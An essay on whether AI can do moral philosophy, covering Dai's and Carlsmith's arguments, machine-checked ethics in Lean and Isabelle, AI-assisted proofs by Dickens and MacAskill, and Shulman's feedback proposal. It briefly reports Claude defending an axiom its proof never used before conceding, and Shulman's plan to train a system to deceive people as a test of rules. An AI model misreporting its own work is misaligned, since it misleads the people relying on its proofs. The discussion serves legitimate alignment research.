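People who had hoped that the Riemann hypothesis was false could run the same checkers as everyone else and get the same result, without having to trust Alpöge, the AI system or the company that built it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* counts it among the values of mathematics that, in principle, nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to verify an argument.

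Suppose instead that a company announces that its AI system has shown that utilitarianism is false, and that a panel of excellent judges agrees. A utilitarian will ask how the panel judged the sheriff's case. If its members thought the sheriff should not frame the man, the utilitarian will say that they assumed what they were supposed to show. To choose a panel that both sides trust, people would first have to agree on much of what the panel is supposed to decide.

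When readers cannot check an argument, they often go by who wrote it. AI makes that harder too. In a discussion under Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), Eli Alshanetsky doubts that philosophy journals can require human authorship, because they have no public method of verifying it.

### Wei Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, has argued for years that these gaps are dangerous. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai starts from the premise that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and lists the ways this might happen once AI is powerful:

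1. People solve the important problems first and program the answers into AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, so that they understand philosophical reasoning as well as mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
3. AI learns to do philosophy from people, or from simulations of them.
4. Everyone agrees to halt technological progress after AI arrives, and people spend thousands or millions of years thinking.
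5. AI systems accept correction from their users, enough of whom care about philosophy to get the questions answered eventually.

Dai thinks each of these is likely to go wrong, given competition between developers and the difficulty of coordinating. One commenter objected that claiming there are "only" so many ways usually shows a lack of imagination. Dai replied that if people have searched for a long time and found only difficult approaches, this is some evidence that the problem is difficult. That seems fair, though the evidence is weak. Dai also grants a significant chance that humanity will be lucky.

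Learning from people, the third way, is closest to how developers train AI now. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) explains why Dai distrusts this approach. A proof can end a debate in mathematics, but in philosophy there may always be another counterargument. Dai compares philosophy to a machine that can revise its answer at any time. The machine may eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody watching can tell whether that answer will change again.

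Dai then divides philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and changing one's outlook along the way, which affects what one proposes and accepts later. A model might learn from examples how to evaluate arguments. But there are few examples of people proposing important new arguments, and nobody can observe the changes in outlook. Developers could train a model to evaluate arguments and then have it search for the ones it rates highest, but Dai sees no reason to be confident that the results would be good without the other two activities.

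This leads to the worry that AI will become much better at technology than at philosophy. Dai's reasons are that the obvious way of training AI in philosophy is risky and that companies will spend more on technical skill because customers pay for it. One commenter replied that humans can only just do philosophy, so AI may have more room to improve on them there than in technology. The commenter also pointed out that technology already advances faster than philosophy. To show that AI makes matters worse, Dai has to show that the gap will widen faster with AI than without it.

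Neither of them had much evidence in 2019. The mathematical results of 2026 show how fast AI can improve where a checker supplies the reward, which supports part of Dai's prediction. The other part, that philosophical skill will fall behind, is harder to test because people would have to measure philosophical skill. Models have certainly improved at philosophy, and by April 2025 Carlsmith already thought they were better at it than most smart undergraduates.

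### Carlsmith on research that is hard to evaluate

Carlsmith's explanation of why philosophy is hard to delegate begins with how people evaluate research. They can evaluate some work just by checking whether a number has gone up. For what he calls normal science, which includes mathematics, they use experiments or formal methods. He calls work "conceptual research" when people can use neither in time and have to evaluate it by thinking and arguing about it. His main examples are philosophy, forecasts of the distant future and some political debates.

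Whether research counts as conceptual here depends on how people test its ideas, not on what kind of thinking produced them. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, and he points to disagreements that have lasted for centuries.

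In January 2026 he returned to the subject in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He describes philosophers as helping people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases, such as whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to this case, but people may care a great deal about extending it in their own way, even if they can't say exactly what that way is.

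If so, good moral philosophy depends partly on contingent facts about humans. Carlsmith doesn't insist on this, but he finds it plausible enough to speak of "human-like" rather than "correct" philosophy. Teaching it to an AI system might then resemble bringing someone up in a culture more than teaching them mathematics. People may also differ even after reflection, and Carlsmith leaves open which of them the system should resemble.

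Carlsmith divides the task into capability and disposition. An AI system has the capability if it can do the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection, and the disposition if it actually does it. He expects capability to come by default, because an AI system that is better than people at everything is also better at this. Such a system would know how people would extend their concept of manipulation to a new case, but it might still reason in some other way.

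He thinks disposition is harder because, as in other conceptual research, developers struggle to train for what they cannot evaluate. Ethics may be harder than the rest. If there is an objectively good way to assess whether a new technology is safe, training in other subjects may lead a model towards it, but that training may not lead a model towards a specifically human way of doing ethics. People can also grade forecasts once the events have happened, but seeing moral opinion change doesn't tell them whether the new opinion is correct.

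Carlsmith and Dai disagree less about capability than they seem to. Carlsmith's claim is close to true by definition for a system that surpasses people at everything, and he accepts that the timing matters. Dai worries about the years before such a system exists. In a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai asks what happens if AI systems overtake people in most fields while the systems' philosophy is still poor or distorted, and suspects that by then it would be too late to pause.

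### Whether philosophy has to come first

Carlsmith nevertheless rejects the idea that people must solve philosophy, or even settle on a method for solving it, before they build very capable AI. He thinks they need to take the next few steps well without knowing the whole path, as they have always had to.

One of his reasons is that the worst things an AI system could do are easy to recognise as bad. Nobody needs a theory of ethics to object to a system that kills people or escapes from its developers' control. He also thinks a concept such as honesty need only be robust enough for the way a particular system uses it. A system that merely avoids dishonesty will reach fewer strange borderline cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible. Finally, people regularly get philosophical questions wrong, often with serious consequences, but they can usually correct themselves later. A well-behaved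 system can often just ask when it is unsure.

So he suggests that developers first build AI systems that follow instructions and do not try to seize control, then use them to study how to make AI philosophy more human-like, and only then trust AI with the most delicate questions.

Carlsmith himself identifies an exception to this order. AI systems will soon be able to predict how people react to what the systems say, so they will constantly face choices about what counts as manipulation. Asking the user may not help. If the user's answer would reverse depending on how the question is worded, the system has to decide what counts as manipulation before it can ask. Developers will also depend on such systems during the early steps, so they can't leave this question until last.

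His reasons make Dai's argument less urgent for many questions, since people can leave those questions open. But moral philosophy still has no checker, and his reasons count against handing the subject over to AI any time soon.

### How mathematicians managed without a machine

The best reply to this argument is that mathematicians trusted one another's proofs for centuries without any proof assistant. Carlsmith himself says that people have judged fairly well whether mathematics is correct just by reading it. They have done so with AI's work too. Nine mathematicians checked the unit distance disproof by reading it. Johnson (2026) reported in *The Washington Post* that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard in June 2026 to grade AI systems' answers to ten problems. Across four systems, seven of the ten problems received a passing grade.

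The reply shows that a subject can do without a machine to check its arguments. If philosophers could judge arguments as reliably as mathematicians judge proofs, they could delegate on the same terms, only more slowly. But mathematicians' judgement was reliable partly because they agreed on what counts as a mistake. When a referee found a gap in a proof, the author usually had to admit it and either fill it or withdraw the claim. A utilitarian faced with the sheriff case can instead accept what utilitarianism implies about it and keep the theory.

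Mathematicians also had fewer bad proofs to deal with. If half of the candidates are right instead of one in 1,000, the same judge, who accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, ends up with a pile in which 90 per cent are right. Referees could rely on something like this when most papers came from trained people who had worked on them for months and had a reputation to lose. AI makes plausible arguments easy to produce, and the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that wrong arguments that look like correct proofs are already straining peer review.

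Ordinary reading would therefore be enough if philosophers had good reason to think that most of an AI system's moral arguments were right to begin with. Bentham's Bulldog and others hope to get that assurance from the system's record on questions people can check. Its record in ethics would help little, because people would still disagree about whether most of its conclusions were right.

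## The view that part of moral philosophy can be machine-checked

A utilitarian and a critic may disagree about whether the sheriff should frame the innocent man, but both accept that utilitarianism implies he should. People who think part of moral philosophy can be machine-checked start from agreements like this. They concede that no program can certify a moral premise, but they argue that many questions in moral philosophy are about what follows from what, or which principles can be true together, and that a kernel can check answers to those as it checks number theory. The results can be used to reward a model in training, to pick the correct derivations out of thousands, and to satisfy a reader who distrusts the model.

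### Theorems that ethics already has

Economists and philosophers proved theorems about ethics long before machines could check them. In most of these theorems, a few principles that look harmless imply something surprising or contradict one another.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a version of utilitarianism from assumptions about rational choice. Suppose each person's preferences between risky prospects satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, so that person i maximises the expected value of a utility function uᵢ. Suppose a social planner's preferences satisfy the same axioms, and the planner always favours a prospect that is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Then the planner must maximise a weighted sum, w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ. The theorem does not make the weights equal, and critics have attacked the assumption that the planner obeys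 the axioms. The economist Peter Diamond objected that if two people need the same indivisible good, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than handing it to one of them. A planner who obeys the axioms and does not mind which of them gets the good cannot prefer the coin toss.

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that a society cannot always respect both unanimous preferences and a minimum of personal liberty. In his example, a prude and a less prudish man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man most wants the prude to have to read it, and his second choice is to read it himself. If each may decide about his own reading, then "nobody reads it" ranks above "the prude reads it", and "the other man reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". But both men prefer the prude reading it to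 the other man reading it, so the ranking is circular.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several theorems about population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Many of the disputes in this field go back to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes one of Arrhenius's theorems, that no ranking of populations can satisfy five conditions at once. One of the conditions, Egalitarian Dominance, is that a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) explains that such proofs build a circle of outcomes, much like Sen's,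 in which some principle requires each outcome to be better than the next.

None of these theorems shows which principle to give up. *On Controllability of AI* also quotes the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who describes choosing a theory of population ethics as choosing "which intuition one is least unwilling to give up". That choice can itself be disputed. Dean Spears and Mark Budolfson proposed extending the word "repugnant" to the conclusion that adding a huge number of barely good lives to an existing population is better than adding very good ones. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) replies that this version, unlike Parfit's, does not seem clearly counterintuitive.

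### Moral and metaphysical arguments in proof assistants

Results like Harsanyi's are already mathematics, so they need little translation. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalizes in Lean the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem that Harsanyi relied on. By 2009, Freek Wiedijk and Tobias Nipkow had each formalized Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, in the older proof assistants Mizar and Isabelle. Arrow had proved that when there are at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator.

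Computers can also look for new theorems of this kind. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014) describes a method that starts with a general proof that if certain principles conflict in a small case, they conflict in every larger one. A program then writes the small case as a logical formula, and another program, called a SAT solver, checks whether the formula can be true. The solver took about five seconds to confirm the small case of a known theorem about ranking sets of objects. Because each test is so quick, the program can go through combinations of principles one after another and report every conflict it finds.

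Arguments about what someone ought to do are harder to machine-check, because logicians disagree about the logic of "ought". In some systems a conflict between two duties makes everything obligatory, which is not what people mean when they say they are torn between two duties. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework that Christoph Benzmüller and colleagues built to handle this disagreement. They define rival logics of obligation on top of Isabelle's general-purpose logic. A philosopher can then write down an argument once, change the logic of obligation, and see whether the conclusion still follows. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool searches for proofs, and its Nitpick tool searches for counterexamples.

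One of their test cases is the Principle of Generic Consistency, Alan Gewirth's amended version of the Golden Rule. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must regard freedom and well-being as necessary goods, must therefore claim a right to them, and, to be consistent, must grant the same right to everyone else who acts for a purpose. David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller published a formal version in Isabelle in October 2018, according to *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019). *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) reports that automated provers helped them find hidden issues in the argument. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* describes these issues as minor and fixable.

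So Gewirth's argument can be made valid, which is worth knowing because it has so many steps. But his critics mostly deny that needing something entitles a person to claim a right to it. Isabelle can be used to identify exactly which assumptions the argument needs for that step, though critics can still reject them.

Learning that a conclusion does not follow can be just as useful. *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026) constructs counter-models for the first part of Spinoza's *Ethics*, which is about God and substance. These are artificial structures in which Spinoza's axioms are true and one of his propositions is false. If Lean accepts such a structure, nobody can derive that proposition from those axioms alone.

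### The inconsistency in Gödel's ontological argument

The most striking discovery so far came from metaphysics. In 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel sketched an argument that a God-like being, one with every "positive" property, necessarily exists. In 2016 Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo published a paper on an inconsistency in this argument, subtitled "a success story for AI in metaphysics".

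The mistake is in Gödel's definition of an essence. He called a property an essence of a thing if anything with that property must also have every property the thing has. He did not require the thing itself to have the essence. A property that nothing could have, such as being round and square, therefore counts as an essence of every object, because nothing could have it without also having the object's properties. Gödel also defined a thing as existing necessarily if each of its essences must belong to something. Being round and square can't belong to anything, so nothing could exist necessarily, but his axioms imply that something could. The logician Dana Scott's version of the argument removes the contradiction by requiring a thing to have its own essence.

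*Proofs Without Nominals* (Benzmüller 2026) settles three further questions about Gödel's argument, including whether it still works with weaker assumptions about possibility. Benzmüller suggested in a talk in Berlin in July 2026 that AI might help, and within a day he had proofs, which he produced with an AI assistant. He did not circulate them at first because they seemed to rely on expressions that Isabelle allows but that the logic of Gödel's argument does not contain.

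He found proofs without these expressions but was still not satisfied. One of Gödel's axioms is that combining any number of positive properties gives a positive property. Taken literally, "any number" includes none, and the new proofs depended on that case. Benzmüller thought this settled the questions "too cheaply to convince", so he required at least two different properties and proved the results again. In one version of the argument, the new requirement made a God-like being impossible until he changed another clause. Isabelle and Lean accepted the proofs under both readings of the axiom, and he had to decide which reading deserved attention.

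### The mere addition paradox

Parfit's mere addition paradox compares three populations. Any welfare level above zero means a life worth living.

| Population | Who is in it | Total welfare | Mean welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | The same 10 people at 100, and 10 more at 20 | 1,200 | 60 |
| B | 20 people at 70 | 1,400 | 70 |

Many people accept these judgements:

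- A+ is not worse than A, because the extra people have lives worth living and nobody else loses anything.
- B is better than A+, because it has a higher total, a higher mean and no inequality.
- B is not better than A. If it were, one could repeat the steps with larger and larger populations until one reached the Repugnant Conclusion.

They also accept that "at least as good as" is transitive, which means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

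These judgements do not yet contradict transitivity, although B may seem to be better than A because it is better than A+, which is no worse than A. Suppose that B is better than A+, and that A cannot be compared with either of them, so that it is neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. Then A+ is not worse than A, and B is not better than A, so all the judgements are true and transitivity still holds.

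To get a contradiction one has to add that any two populations can be compared, an assumption usually called completeness. In Lean the argument looks like this:

```
abbrev Better {P : Type} (atLeast : P → P → Prop) (x y : P) : Prop :=
  atLeast x y ∧ ¬ atLeast y x

theorem mere_addition {P : Type} (atLeast : P → P → Prop) (A Aplus B : P)
    (h1 : ¬ Better atLeast A Aplus)
    (h2 : Better atLeast B Aplus)
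    (h3 : ¬ Better atLeast B A)
    (htrans : ∀ x y z, atLeast x y → atLeast y z → atLeast x z)
    (hcomp : ∀ x y, atLeast x y ∨ atLeast y x) : False := by
  have s1 : atLeast Aplus A :=
    (hcomp Aplus A).elim id
      (fun h => Classical.byContradiction (fun n => h1 ⟨h, n⟩))
  have s2 : atLeast B A := htrans B Aplus A h2.1 s1
  have s3 : atLeast A B :=
    Classical.byContradiction (fun n => h3 ⟨s2, n⟩)
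  exact h2.2 (htrans Aplus A B s1 s3)
```

The first two lines define "better": x is better than y if x is at least as good as y and y is not at least as good as x. The assumptions `h1`, `h2` and `h3` are the three judgements, `htrans` is transitivity and `hcomp` is completeness. The word `False` stands for a contradiction. The proof then takes four steps:

1. By completeness, either A+ is at least as good as A or A is at least as good as A+. If only the second were true, A would be better than A+, which `h1` denies. So A+ is at least as good as A.
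2. B is at least as good as A+, so by transitivity B is at least as good as A.
3. B is not better than A, so A must also be at least as good as B.
4. A+ is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as B, so A+ is at least as good as B. But B is better than A+, which rules this out.

If someone deletes the line with `hcomp`, Lean stops at the first step, so an author who had never thought about completeness would have to notice it there. The assumption is easy to miss because "not worse than" and "at least as good as" mean the same thing for numbers, and the table is full of numbers. Those numbers give a reader reason to accept the three judgements, but they don't appear in the Lean version because the proof uses only the judgements.

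Lean cannot determine which assumption to drop. A total utilitarian drops `h3` and accepts that B is better than A. Someone who thinks it bad to add people who are much worse off than the rest may drop `h1`. Others drop completeness, and the philosopher Larry Temkin has argued for dropping transitivity.

Xavier Parent and Benzmüller tested Temkin's proposal in Isabelle in *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023). They write that A+ is "not worse than (and hence at least as good as) A", an inference that needs completeness. They don't need this step for their contradiction, because they also assume that A is better than B. Since B is better than A+, transitivity implies that A is better than A+, which contradicts the claim that A+ is not worse than A. In conversation, it is easy to confuse their assumption with the weaker assumption that B is not better than A, which would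 yield a contradiction only with completeness.

They then asked whether one could keep some weaker form of transitivity. Using Isabelle, they found that it is enough to rule out circles in which each thing is better than the next. They also found that, on two of three ways of defining what is best, one can keep the rule that "better than" is transitive even if "at least as good as" is not. Parent and Benzmüller think philosophers had generally overlooked these options. Isabelle took 1 minute and 50 seconds on an ordinary Apple computer to check the main file for their system of logic, which contains 82 problems.

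The result about "better than" depends on how Parent and Benzmüller encode the problem. If one ranks the three populations directly, that rule gives no way out, since A is better than B and B is better than A+, so A is better than A+. Parent and Benzmüller get a way out because they rank possible worlds instead, and their encoding lets the same population occur in several worlds of different value. The encoding also allows a world to contain more than one of the populations, and in one model that Nitpick produced for them, a world contains both A and A+. They checked the models by hand and found them correct, and the models are correct answers to the question they put to Isabelle. Only people can judge whether that is the question Temkin raised, just as only people can answer Buzzard's first question about Lean code.

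### What formalization costs now

For the first decade of this work, a philosopher who wanted to formalize an argument had to learn a proof assistant or find a collaborator who knew one. *EconCSLib* (Garg 2026) describes how far AI has removed that obstacle in a neighbouring field, the mathematics of markets, voting and fair division. By July 2026, Garg's project had formalized 20 research papers completely and four in part, in 986,391 lines of Lean, none of which he wrote himself.

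Formalizing one paper in Lean uses about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription. At the prices OpenAI charges for individual use, the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost about $16,000, or roughly $900 each. Many of these papers rely on continuous probability, which takes a lot of work to formalize in Lean, and two of them took well over 100,000 lines each. A typical argument in population ethics is far shorter and should cost much less.

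Garg found no fatal mistakes in the papers, but he did find unstated assumptions and some true theorems whose published proofs were wrong. One theorem, for instance, held only if certain probabilities stayed away from 0 and 1, a condition left unstated in the paper. Moral philosophers would probably benefit most from finding unstated assumptions, since they also rarely write down everything they assume.

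The bottleneck was again the translation. To check it, Garg has one model turn the Lean statements back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another compare the result with the original. But these models may share the mistakes of the model that wrote the code. People have checked only a few statements, and Garg admits that he cannot tell whether the Lean definition of one standard algorithm matches what researchers mean by it. Researchers in his field at least agree on what that algorithm is, whereas philosophers would have to settle what exploitation is before they could check a formal definition of it.

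### Proofs that AI has written for ethics

Michael Dickens, who writes about ethics and charity, expects AI to be bad at most philosophy because nobody knows how to train it or judge the results. He makes an exception for proofs in ethics, which have led to important advances and are mostly easier than the proofs mathematics students write. The hard part is finding a set of principles whose consequences are worth knowing, and an AI system can try many sets quickly.

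As a first test, Dickens asked Claude for new impossibility proofs in three sessions, with different guidance in each. He checked the results for correctness only quickly.

| What Claude set out to prove | Dickens's verdict |
|---|---|
| Being uncertain between moral theories does not let anyone escape Arrhenius's theorem | Somewhat interesting, but intuitively obvious |
| A view that values both total welfare and reducing the most serious individual complaints either violates transitivity or reduces to a single scale | Uninteresting, because the definition of reducing complaints does all the work |
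| No AI agent can satisfy five reasonable conditions for being aligned | Uninteresting, because it is a trivial special case of Sen's theorem |

A commenter who had tried language models on formal philosophy was harsher. The commenter wrote that the result about Arrhenius is obvious because his theorem covers any complete and transitive ranking of populations, including one reached by weighing several theories. Claude had also introduced an axiom called Agreement that the proof never used. It nearly admitted this, then defended the axiom, and finally conceded that the result held without it. Another proof contained an axiom about populations that differ "by at most some fixed bounded amount", followed by examples. The commenter pointed out that any two populations differ by some bounded amount, and asked why a formal axiom included examples.

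A proof assistant would have helped with some of these faults. Lean warns about unused assumptions, and its axioms cannot include "for example". But Lean would have accepted the trivial special case of Sen's theorem without a warning. A developer who rewarded a model for every impossibility proof that Lean accepted would probably get thousands of similarly trivial proofs.

The commenter was puzzled that models good at mathematics were so poor at formal philosophy, and suggested that they had learned from a lot of bad philosophical writing. William MacAskill, a philosopher who worked with AI for months, had a better experience. He used it to develop a theory of population ethics that he calls the saturation view, which Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) sets out in draft.

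The theory starts from a short proof about variety. The proof compares two worlds with the same number of people. The first contains very different people who all have good lives, some slightly better than others. The second contains only exact copies of the first world's best-off person. If everyone in the first world were raised to the level of the best-off, that world would be better by the Pareto principle, since some people would gain and nobody would lose. It would then have the same number of people at each welfare level as the world of copies, so by Anonymity, another common principle, the two would be equally good. The world of copies is therefore better than the original varied world. MacAskill finds this hard to believe, and thinks a world is better if it contains many kinds of good experience.

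On the saturation view, extra copies of an experience therefore add less and less value. The value of a world is

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s).

Here s is a type of experience, and I⁺(s) is the amount of positive welfare in experiences of that type or similar ones. The function φ rises more and more slowly towards 1, and C(s) is the upper limit on what the type can contribute. The second integral does the same for suffering. MacAskill also assumes that barely good experiences cover only a small part of the range of types, so that no number of them can match a rich and varied world. He keeps the judgements behind the mere addition paradox, but only for comparisons in which variety stays the same. At some step towards the Repugnant Conclusion, no population meets that condition, so the argument cannot continue.

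In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that he had had the central idea a year and a half or two years earlier. He could see how to state it for separate types but lacked the mathematical training to make it continuous, which ChatGPT Pro could do. Wiblin, who interviewed him in February 2026, also credits the model with formal work beyond MacAskill's training. MacAskill spent $1,000 on it in his busiest month, and it once took 70 minutes to answer a single request. He thinks it was useful because population ethics is precise enough for mathematics, but few mathematicians have worked on it.

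Checking the output was harder. The model would define a term one way on page three and another way on page eight. When the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who is working with MacAskill on the theory, gave the model a conjecture, it produced a complicated proof that turned out to be wrong. MacAskill often had several models check one another. A proof assistant would have been a better check for both problems, since a definition in Lean cannot change halfway through and the kernel rejects an incomplete proof.

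Machine-checking would not have helped with the objections to MacAskill's theory itself. Because suffering saturates too, the theory implies that adding a huge amount of suffering together with one barely good life is sometimes better than doing nothing. MacAskill regards such cases as the strongest argument against his theory. The theory also violates General Non-Extreme Priority, one of the five conditions in Arrhenius's theorem, so he offers two weaker conditions in its place. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that the theory rests on no independent facts about the world, and that MacAskill fitted it to his own intuitions and those of his collaborators, including the AI models he thanks. He admits the first part, and says he chose much of the structure because it avoids conclusions he finds unacceptable.

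AI systems have become much better at mathematics since Claude wrote its proofs for Dickens and ChatGPT misled Tarsney. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis should have no trouble with a four-step derivation, but it is much less clear that it would have come up with the idea of comparing a varied world with a world of copies. The proof based on that comparison needs only two familiar principles, yet MacAskill says philosophers had not discussed the problem it reveals.

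### How much of ethics this reaches

The commenter on Dickens's trial guessed that about a tenth of papers in analytic philosophy contain a proof of some kind, and added that any valid argument is a proof once someone has spelled it out. In principle, then, people could check almost any moral argument with a kernel, but for most arguments they would gain little. In the mere addition theorem, the statement and its definition are about as long as the proof, so anyone who has read the assumptions carefully has already done much of the work of checking it. The kernel was more useful in the Riemann case, where it saved people from having to check 17 million lines themselves.

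Philosophers would gain more from machine checking where many principles interact. Twelve principles can be combined in 4,095 ways, more than anyone will examine by hand. An AI system could write the principles in a formal language, a solver could sort the combinations into consistent and inconsistent ones, and Lean could certify the answers. Utilitarians and their opponents could both use the results, which would not depend on which principles are true. Both sides could also use them to correct mistakes they share, such as the belief that the mere addition judgements conflict even if completeness is not assumed.

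Such charts will cover population ethics, voting and fair division better than the rest of the subject, because people already reason about rankings and quantities in those areas. Much of moral philosophy consists of comparing cases and asking whether some difference between them matters. For example, philosophers ask whether it is worse to kill someone than to let them die, and whether a promise still binds if the person who made it was misled. A formal argument can take an answer to such a question as a premise, but philosophers' work on the question comes first. How much more machines could do depends on whether anything besides people's judgements can support an answer.

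Until then, the words "verified in Lean" could easily mislead people about ethics. A company could truthfully announce that Lean had verified an argument for framing the innocent man, and only readers who checked its assumptions would see that utilitarianism is one of them.

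## The view that good judgement can be carried over from checkable subjects

A proof assistant's kernel cannot check the premises that most moral disputes depend on. The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who wrote *Can AI do philosophy?* as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, thinks AI might get them right anyway. On this view, a good record on questions that people can check gives some reason to trust an AI system on moral questions.

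Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60 per cent that people could, in principle, build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions, but does not predict when. Bentham's Bulldog also considers it likely that AI would at least come closer to those answers than people do. This weaker claim matters more to anyone deciding whether to delegate moral judgement to AI, because the alternative is fallible human judgement.

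### Knowledge that nobody can verify

The main argument is an analogy with things people already know but can't verify directly. For example, stars go on existing after they have receded beyond the visible universe. The universe is billions of years old, and did not begin five minutes ago with false traces of age. No leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. Few people would deny knowing these things.

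Bentham's Bulldog adds examples from philosophy, such as the falsehood of average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being. Evolution selected people for having children, and their ability to do philosophy was a by-product of general intelligence. Developers will aim at philosophical competence more directly, so Bentham's Bulldog expects AI to become better at it than people are.

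A commenter on Forethought's newsletter objected to the lesson drawn from the example of distant stars. People believe in those stars because a well-tested physical theory implies they exist, and that theory gives no special role to the limit of what humans can see. The observations that support the theory therefore also support the belief. The commenter thinks ethics works the same way, but someone who doubts that any part of a moral theory has been tested could use the same point against the analogy.

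Average utilitarianism is a better example for Bentham's Bulldog, because observation played no part in refuting it. Philosophers reject it mainly for what it implies about particular cases. For instance, it implies that if everyone alive were being tortured, creating more people and torturing them slightly less would be an improvement. Anyone who claims to know that this implication is false already trusts a moral judgement that nobody has tested, and has little reason to rule out that an AI system could make such judgements well. Someone who doesn't claim to know this can reject the analogy.

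If people know moral truths only because those truths depend on human attitudes, an AI system might lack the access that people have. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AI would then have an easier task, because what people would value under ideal conditions is a question about people. That is right in principle, but nobody can create those conditions to check the answer.

Another worry is that a system that has never felt pain may be unable to see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog points out that current models, having learned from human writing, already agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. If consciousness turns out to be necessary, Bentham's Bulldog suggests building conscious AI for moral reflection. But learning from human writing helps only where the writers were right, and building conscious AI for this purpose requires people to know which systems are conscious.

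### Whether competence comes by default

Bentham's Bulldog rates current models above most undergraduates in philosophy and below doctoral students. Later versions should at least match very sharp human philosophers, which would make them sensible advisers. But they would probably also disagree as much as human philosophers do, leaving the hardest questions open.

A more hopeful possibility is that AI will become good at philosophy as a by-product of becoming good at everything else, as humans did. Bentham's Bulldog is unsure whether this will happen. Reasoning may only make beliefs more consistent, in which case a system that starts with the wrong moral beliefs will end up with beliefs that are consistent but still wrong.

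The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural one. He thinks it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and that it advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers. He argues for this mostly by trying to show that each supposed difference is trivial or rests on a wrong description of philosophy or science. If he is right, the abilities that make AI good at science should also help it with philosophy.

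Wei Dai disagrees, because people understand the methods of mathematics and science well enough to write much of them down. Mathematics has axiomatic set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, a formal recipe for prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Neither is complete, but Dai knows of nothing comparable for philosophy, and would find it suspicious if the same training happened to work as well for philosophy as for mathematics and science.

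Even if Williamson is right about methods, AI systems get much less feedback on their moral beliefs. A system that decided that 2 + 2 = 5 would soon fail at its tasks. A system with a badly mistaken moral doctrine might succeed at everything it tried to do. (There may also be a selection effect. Questions tend to leave philosophy once someone finds a reliable way of answering them, as happened with much of physics, so the ones that remain are the ones without such a method.)

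### Shulman's proposal

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, has proposed a way of borrowing feedback from other subjects. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described it roughly as follows:

1. People write down rules of good reasoning in ordinary language. One might be to state a hypothesis before looking at the data. Another might be to ask whether an argument would still seem convincing if it favoured the other political side.
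2. Developers train AI systems to follow such rules, and use another AI system to judge whether they do. Anthropic already trains models on written principles in this way, a method it calls constitutional AI.
3. Researchers test the systems on questions with known answers and keep the rules that work best.
4. They keep the set of rules small, because a long enough list could smuggle in the answers somebody wanted.
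5. They train a system to deceive people while obeying the rules. If it succeeds, the rules need tightening.
6. They apply the surviving rules to questions that nobody can check.

Shulman cites Registered Reports as evidence that a simple rule can make a large difference. These are studies that a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. He says that only about half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate, while Registered Reports replicate about as often as they should. For harder questions, he suggests giving a system only the evidence available in 1900 and testing whether its rules lead it towards quantum mechanics.

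Bentham's Bulldog describes a more ambitious version, in which whole superintelligent systems compete. The systems might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, whether they trust judgements about cases over general principles, or how much they value simplicity. People would see which systems do best in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, and then ask the winners moral questions. Combining the answers of several winners would reduce the effect of any one system's quirks.

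The proposal assumes that habits that lead to right answers in checkable subjects also lead to right answers in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog admits that they may not, because success in science may come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics may depend on starting from the right intuitions.

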